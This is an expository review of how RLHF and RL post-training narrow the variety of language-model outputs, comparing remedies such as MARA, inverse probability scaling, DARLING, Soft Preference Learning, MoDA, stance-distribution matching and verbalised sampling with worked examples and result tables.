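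A fairer comparison uses models of equal accuracy. Think without its reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on maths both got about 49% of the algebra problems right. RL-Zero's correct solutions were twice as varied, and voting added 15 points to its score, compared with 7 for Think. The variety in its correct solutions is probably a sign that its errors are varied too, which makes voting work. It can't change the vote directly, since all correct solutions count for the same answer.

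Voting lowers accuracy when the most common answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, a vote over 16 attempts is right only about 21% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, voting lowered Think's accuracy from 8.6% to 6.9%. It also lowered the base model's accuracy from 10.0% to 8.6%, and several RL-Zero models lost more than Think did, so the loss doesn't require a narrow model.

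On TruthfulQA, narrowing does show in how often the right answer appears at all. The table compares the chance that the first attempt is right with the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right. The second figure matters when a unit test or other check can pick out the right answer.

| Task | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 2% → 14% | 88% → 96% | 81% → 98% |
| MATH algebra | 50% → 76% | 77% → 79% | 71% → 81% |
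| MBPP | 24% → 54% | 44% → 58% | 38% → 53% |
| TruthfulQA | 10% → 29% | 9% → 19% | 8% → 20% |

Extra attempts usually help the base model more than the post-trained models, and on TruthfulQA they give the base model a clear lead. On algebra, Think's lead over the base model shrinks from 27 points to 3, and Instruct overtakes Think. For most of these tasks, though, a narrow model that is usually right is still the better choice at 16 attempts.

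The advantage of trained models can reverse with more attempts. Karouzos and colleagues cite work in which base models overtook versions trained with verifiable rewards when both had many attempts. Dang and colleagues found that the chance of solving a problem in several attempts fell quickly during SFT, even as first attempts improved, and that reinforcement learning did not restore it. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports a further decline as reinforcement learning continues. A developer who tracks only first attempts would see steady improvement and miss this decline.

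## Ways to keep good outputs varied

Many of the researchers who traced the loss of variety also proposed remedies. Some change the reward or the regulariser (the part of the objective that restrains the policy, usually the KL penalty). Others specify how often each kind of answer should appear, or change only the prompt.

### Raising the reward of rare good answers

Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), proposed by GX-Chen and colleagues, uses the formula for the target distribution in reverse. It raises the reward of a rare good answer by just enough to make it as likely as a common one. For each batch of responses, the method works as follows:

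1. Set a threshold, and count every response that scores above it as good.
2. Among the good responses, take the one most likely under the reference model as the anchor, $z$.
3. Replace the reward of every good response $y$ with $r(z) + \beta \log\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$, and leave the other rewards alone.

Suppose a reference model solves a problem by algebra 90% of the time and by geometry 10%, and both solutions earn a reward of 1. The standard objective keeps the ratio at 9 to 1. With MARA and β = 0.1, algebra is the anchor and its reward stays at 1, while geometry's reward rises to $1 + 0.1 \ln 9 \approx 1.22$. The bonus of 0.22 multiplies geometry's weight in the target distribution by 9, so each method gets half the probability.

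In GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with random choices of 1 or 2, many MARA runs, unlike the ordinary ones, learned the required format and still gave both numbers about equally often. The results were more modest on chatbot requests, which used a learned reward. The table includes scores from a second reward model not used in training.

| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Second reward model's score | Kinds of answer in ten | Average embedding distance |
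|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.0 | 0.220 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.9 | 0.192 |
| RLOO with MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.1 | 0.186 |
| RLOO with MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.6 | 0.193 |

MARA with forward KL improves on RLOO by about two standard errors in both score and kinds of answer, but with reverse KL the extra variety is within the noise. On their project page, GX-Chen and colleagues describe MARA as improving diversity with no loss in quality, though neither version restored the embedding distance that training had removed.

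MARA equalises the probability of individual texts rather than of kinds of answer. If joke A has a thousand acceptable wordings and joke B has ten, making every wording equally likely gives joke A 99% of the total probability.

### Dividing the reward by frequency

Inverse probability scaling, from Sinha and colleagues, corrects the learning process instead of the target. It divides each answer's reward by that answer's share of the group, which cancels the advantage common answers get from being sampled more often. Suppose a group of 16 responses contains joke A 12 times and joke B 4 times, and each response has a reward of 1. Scaling raises the reward to 1/0.75, or about 1.33, for each A response and to 1/0.25, or 4, for each B response. The total reward is then 16 for each joke.

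Sinha and colleagues prove for a simplified policy that each outcome's share settles in proportion to its reward. Two jokes with rewards of 1.0 and 0.8 would end up at 56% and 44%, with no exponential to magnify the gap. But the shares depend on the reward's zero point, which is arbitrary in a reward model trained on comparisons. Adding 5 to both scores changes the split to 51/49, and a negative score has no meaningful share. The method is therefore better suited to checks that give 1 or 0 than to learned rewards.

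The method also needs outcomes that repeat within a group. On the causal-diagram task, it raised the share of valid answers found from 16% to 44%, but groups of four reached only 18%, presumably because four samples give a poor estimate of how common each answer is. The 44% was the best result from 15 combinations of group size and a lower limit on each answer's estimated share. Long free-form answers almost never repeat word for word, so developers would first need a way to sort them into kinds. Sinha and colleagues add that the method doesn't carry over directly to PPO, which learns from a value model's estimates.

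They report large gains for models that write molecules as text. On one task, their method found 1,478 high-scoring molecules, while the standard method, REINVENT, found one. This comparison may overstate the new method's advantage. In it, REINVENT failed to find 100 such molecules in 5,000 reward evaluations, but when GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT on a task with the same name and threshold, it needed about 1,400.

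### Multiplying quality by distinctness

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a method that sorts free-form answers into kinds using a classifier trained on human judgements of whether two responses are essentially the same. A response's distinctness is the share of the other responses to the same prompt that differ from it, and its reward is its quality score multiplied by its distinctness.

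In their example, a model writes four jokes about programming, two of which play on the double meaning of "bug". Each bug joke differs from two of the other three, so its distinctness is 2/3, while the other two jokes have a distinctness of 1. If all four have a quality of 0.9, the bug jokes earn 0.6 and the others 0.9. An original but worthless joke, with a quality near zero, still earns almost nothing. (The product depends on the zero point too, since adding a constant to the quality scores changes how much a duplicate loses.)

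One study trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real chatbot requests with a learned reward model. One of the alternatives it tried was DivPO, a version of DPO that prefers the most distinctive of the good responses and rejects the least distinctive.

| Training | Length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval | Distinct answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.3 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.1 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.3 |
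| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.5 |

Ordinary GRPO removed 60% of the distinct answers, far more than in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment. This is some of the clearest evidence that training on a learned reward can severely narrow outputs, even in an already post-trained model. DARLING kept the variety and produced better answers, perhaps because a policy that tries more kinds of answer finds more good ones. The 70-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern, with 2.3 distinct answers after GRPO and 4.3 after DARLING.

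The count of distinct answers isn't fully independent of DARLING's training, because the benchmark's classifier was trained on the same human judgements as DARLING's. The win rates don't have this problem, but they are based on GPT-4o's judgements rather than people's.

### Changing the regulariser

Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which gives variety and closeness to the reference model separate weights. With $w$ for the weight on entropy, the objective is

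$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] + w\,H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$$

and the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/w}\; e^{r(y)/w}$$

Setting $w = \beta$ recovers the standard objective. If annotators prefer joke A to joke B 60% of the time and the reference model tells both equally often, the standard target at β = 0.1 gives joke B a probability of 1.7%. Raising $w$ to 0.2 increases that to 12%, and raising $w$ to 1 increases it to 40%, the same as joke B's share of the annotators' preferences.

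But a large $w$ also weakens the reference model's influence. At $w = 1$ and β = 0.1, the formula raises reference probabilities to the power 0.1. A garbled text that is $10^{20}$ times less likely than a fluent one under the reference model is then only 100 times less likely, before counting the reward, and there are far more garbled texts than fluent ones. Slocum and colleagues found that quality declined at high $w$ and that values between β and 1 worked best.

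The usual way to get more variety is to raise the sampling temperature. In tests with Mistral-7B, Soft Preference Learning gave better answers than DPO with a raised temperature at a similar level of variety. At a temperature of 1.4, one of the DPO model's two-sentence stories about a doctor broke down into fragments of code. The stories from Soft Preference Learning, with $w$ at twice β, stayed mostly readable, though one mentioned a "Brenden" without explaining who he was. Models trained with Soft Preference Learning also solved more hard maths problems when given several attempts.

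Preference matching, from Xiao and colleagues, drops the reference model from the target and sets the weight on entropy to 1. The target becomes proportional to $e^{r}$, which, for two responses, exactly reproduces the annotators' split. To avoid gibberish, the practical version applies only to responses that resemble natural language. This version reduced the divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

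Matching preferences isn't always desirable when there are many possible responses. Suppose 90 clumsy jokes each lose to joke A nine times out of ten. Each gets a ninth of A's probability, but together they get 86% of the probability in a target distribution that also includes A and B. Paraphrases cause a similar distortion, because each wording of a joke gets its own share.

Other proposals change the type of divergence. Li, Zhou and colleagues describe the divergence term in their method as a form of rehearsal, because training keeps returning to samples from the initial policy and the policy must keep giving them some probability. This also stopped the model from losing skills outside the training tasks. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on training with verifiable rewards, reviews work that removed, weakened or replaced the KL penalty. It concludes, however, that such changes can improve coverage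 but often cause reward hacking or lower accuracy on the first attempt.

### Giving the model numbered roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents MoDA, a method that lets users switch on variety. It adds an instruction such as "You are role 3" to the prompt. During training, six roles answer the same request, and each answer earns a bonus for its embedding distance from the most similar of the other five. Because the bonus depends on the nearest answer, one eccentric response can't earn it for the whole group.

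An answer gets this bonus only if its quality score passes a threshold specific to the request. To set the threshold, the method scores five answers from the initial model and adds a margin to the lowest score. Separate penalties discourage excessive length, switching languages and mentioning the role.

The paper's title comes from a test that asks a model for a shade of blue 100 times. The initial Qwen3-8B named 18 different shades, and the trained model named 40. On the open-ended tests, the trained model scored 0.48 for embedding-based diversity, against 0.27 for the best DivPO version. Its average score on seven general tests, including maths and factual knowledge, was 10.3 points higher than the initial model's.

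Without a role in the prompt, the model is meant to behave as usual, which is convenient for factual questions. But many users who each ask for one joke may still get the same one, unless the product assigns them different roles.

*Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Compute Scaling* applies a similar idea to reasoning, with a prefix or a specialist model for each approach. If a model uses geometry in 5% of its attempts, a set of 16 attempts includes at least one geometric one 56% of the time. Splitting the 16 evenly between algebra and geometry guarantees eight geometric ones. Training Qwen2.5-7B this way was four times as efficient as standard training and raised the highest success rate that repeated sampling could reach.

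### Who sets the distribution

In stance-distribution matching, proposed by Dierking and colleagues, developers set a target mix of views for contested questions, such as 60% for one side and 40% for the other. Training maximises the usual KL-penalised reward while keeping the policy's mix of views close to the target. A language model labels the view in each response, and PPO-like updates adjust the policy. In a test with two cultural values, the method raised the reward on one while moving the mix of views on the other towards its target.

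Dierking and colleagues show that the best policy changes the share of responses each view gets but keeps the ordinary RLHF distribution within each view. If ordinary training would give two views 98% and 2% of responses, meeting a 60/40 target exactly makes every response expressing the second view 20 times as likely. The probabilities of those responses relative to each other don't change, so if they all made the same argument before, they still do.

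The other remedies also set a distribution, though less openly. Suppose the reference model tells joke A 90% of the time and joke B 10%, and 60% of annotators prefer A. At β = 0.1, the targets are:

| Method | Joke A | Joke B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Soft Preference Learning, $w$ = 0.2 | 96% | 4% |
| Soft Preference Learning, $w$ = 1 | 65% | 35% |
| Preference matching | 60% | 40% |
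| MARA, if both jokes pass the threshold | 50% | 50% |
| Stance-distribution matching | set by the developer | set by the developer |

For jokes, any of the last few rows would probably do. For moral or political questions, the choice needs a justification. Matching annotators' preferences gives influence to whoever the company hired, and matching a national survey favours that country's majority. An even split gives a fringe view as much space as a common one. Someone must also decide which questions are contested, since a fixed share for each side would be wrong on a question of fact. Dierking and colleagues leave the target to the developer, which makes the decision explicit but doesn't justify it.

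### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalised sampling needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. Zhang and colleagues argue that even a collapsed model will vary its answers under this prompt, because the most likely reply is now a list that resembles the range of jokes in the pretraining data, rather than the single most typical joke.

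When asked directly to name a US state, Claude Sonnet 4 answered California 95% of the time and Texas nearly all the rest. When it was asked instead for a probability distribution over state names, the probabilities it gave, averaged over ten replies, had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the frequencies of state names in a public pretraining dataset.

For creative writing, they compared this prompt with a direct request and with a request for five answers without probabilities. The first three rows give average embedding distances as percentages, and the last three give people's ratings, from 1 to 4, of how different two outputs were.

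| | Direct | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, embedding distance | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, embedding distance | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, embedding distance | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Variety, measured by embedding distance, was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with a direct request. Just asking for five jokes produced nearly all of the gain for jokes by both measures. For stories, people noticed almost no difference until the prompt also asked for probabilities.

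These distances don't measure how many different jokes a user could eventually get. The researchers collected 30 outputs per topic, in six lists of five. A model that repeated the same five jokes in every list would score 83% as high as one that told 30 jokes, all equally different from one another, because only 75 of the 435 pairs of outputs would be identical.

The average quality of poems, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, stayed about the same. It fell somewhat with the basic prompt, especially for smaller models such as GPT-4.1 mini. In larger models, asking the model to reason first or to continue over several turns avoided this loss and even improved quality. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues report no loss of factual accuracy or safety in separate tests.

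### Whether a prompt can be enough

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that training determines the loss of diversity and that changes at inference time (when the model is in use) can't fix it on their own. Their evidence is narrower than this conclusion, because the only inference-time change they tested was removing the written reasoning. They did not try asking the model for several answers, as in verbalised sampling.

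Zhang and colleagues' results for Tulu 3 are evidence against the general claim. After DPO, poems from direct requests had 23.8% of the base model's variety, while poems from verbalised sampling had 66.8%. The trained model could therefore still produce much of the variety, although it rarely did so in response to a direct request. Dierking and colleagues' experiments also support this conclusion, since brief training on a different task restored their models' ability to express views that seemed lost.

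The two sets of results are compatible if training mostly changes what a model does when asked for one answer. Karouzos and colleagues are right that the cause lies in the weights, and a third of the variety in Tulu's poems did not return. Their Olmo models are also a tenth the size of this Tulu model, and verbalised sampling helps smaller models less. A direct test would run the verbalised sampling prompt on the model from each stage of Olmo 3's training.

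A prompt helps only the people who use it, and most users will go on asking for one joke. Olmo's partial recovery after SFT on more varied sources suggests that developers could make default outputs more varied by broadening the SFT data.

### Spreading probability over mistakes

Methods that spread probability over every answer a reward model scores highly also give probability to answers it overrates. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that more diversity can preserve undesirable kinds of answer if the reward favours them or doesn't penalise them enough.

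In the earlier three-answer example of overoptimisation, the reward model scores the worst answer highest, at 0.64, and the best answer at 0.54, so both count as good with a MARA threshold of 0.5.

| Target | Share of the worst answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2% | 0.74 |
| Standard, β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.82 |
| MARA, β = 0.1 | 46% | 0.65 |
| Standard, β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.47 |
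| MARA, β = 0.02 | 50% | 0.65 |

At β = 0.1, the standard objective does better because the reference model's low probability for the worst answer still keeps that answer rare. MARA removes this protection from every answer above the threshold, and its bonus is largest for the answers with the lowest probability under the reference model. Under stronger optimisation, MARA does better because the standard objective puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, whose score here is a mistake. Spreading probability therefore limits the harm from one large scoring error, but it lowers quality when the reference model was already suppressing that error.

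Raising the threshold wouldn't help in this example, because the mistake has the highest score of all. Inverse probability scaling has a similar weakness. If an overrated answer appears once in a group of 16, the scaling multiplies its reward by 16, or by 5 with the floor that Sinha and colleagues used for their best result. These methods are safer with verifiable rewards, provided the check is sound. If a unit test accepts a broken program, they would spread probability to that program too.

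Measures of variety won't reveal a flaw that all the answers share. In an example from Li, Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for one suggestion for where to buy a leather wallet, without the reasoning. Before training, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered "Amazon" four times out of four. After training with DARLING, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, but it included its reasoning every time.
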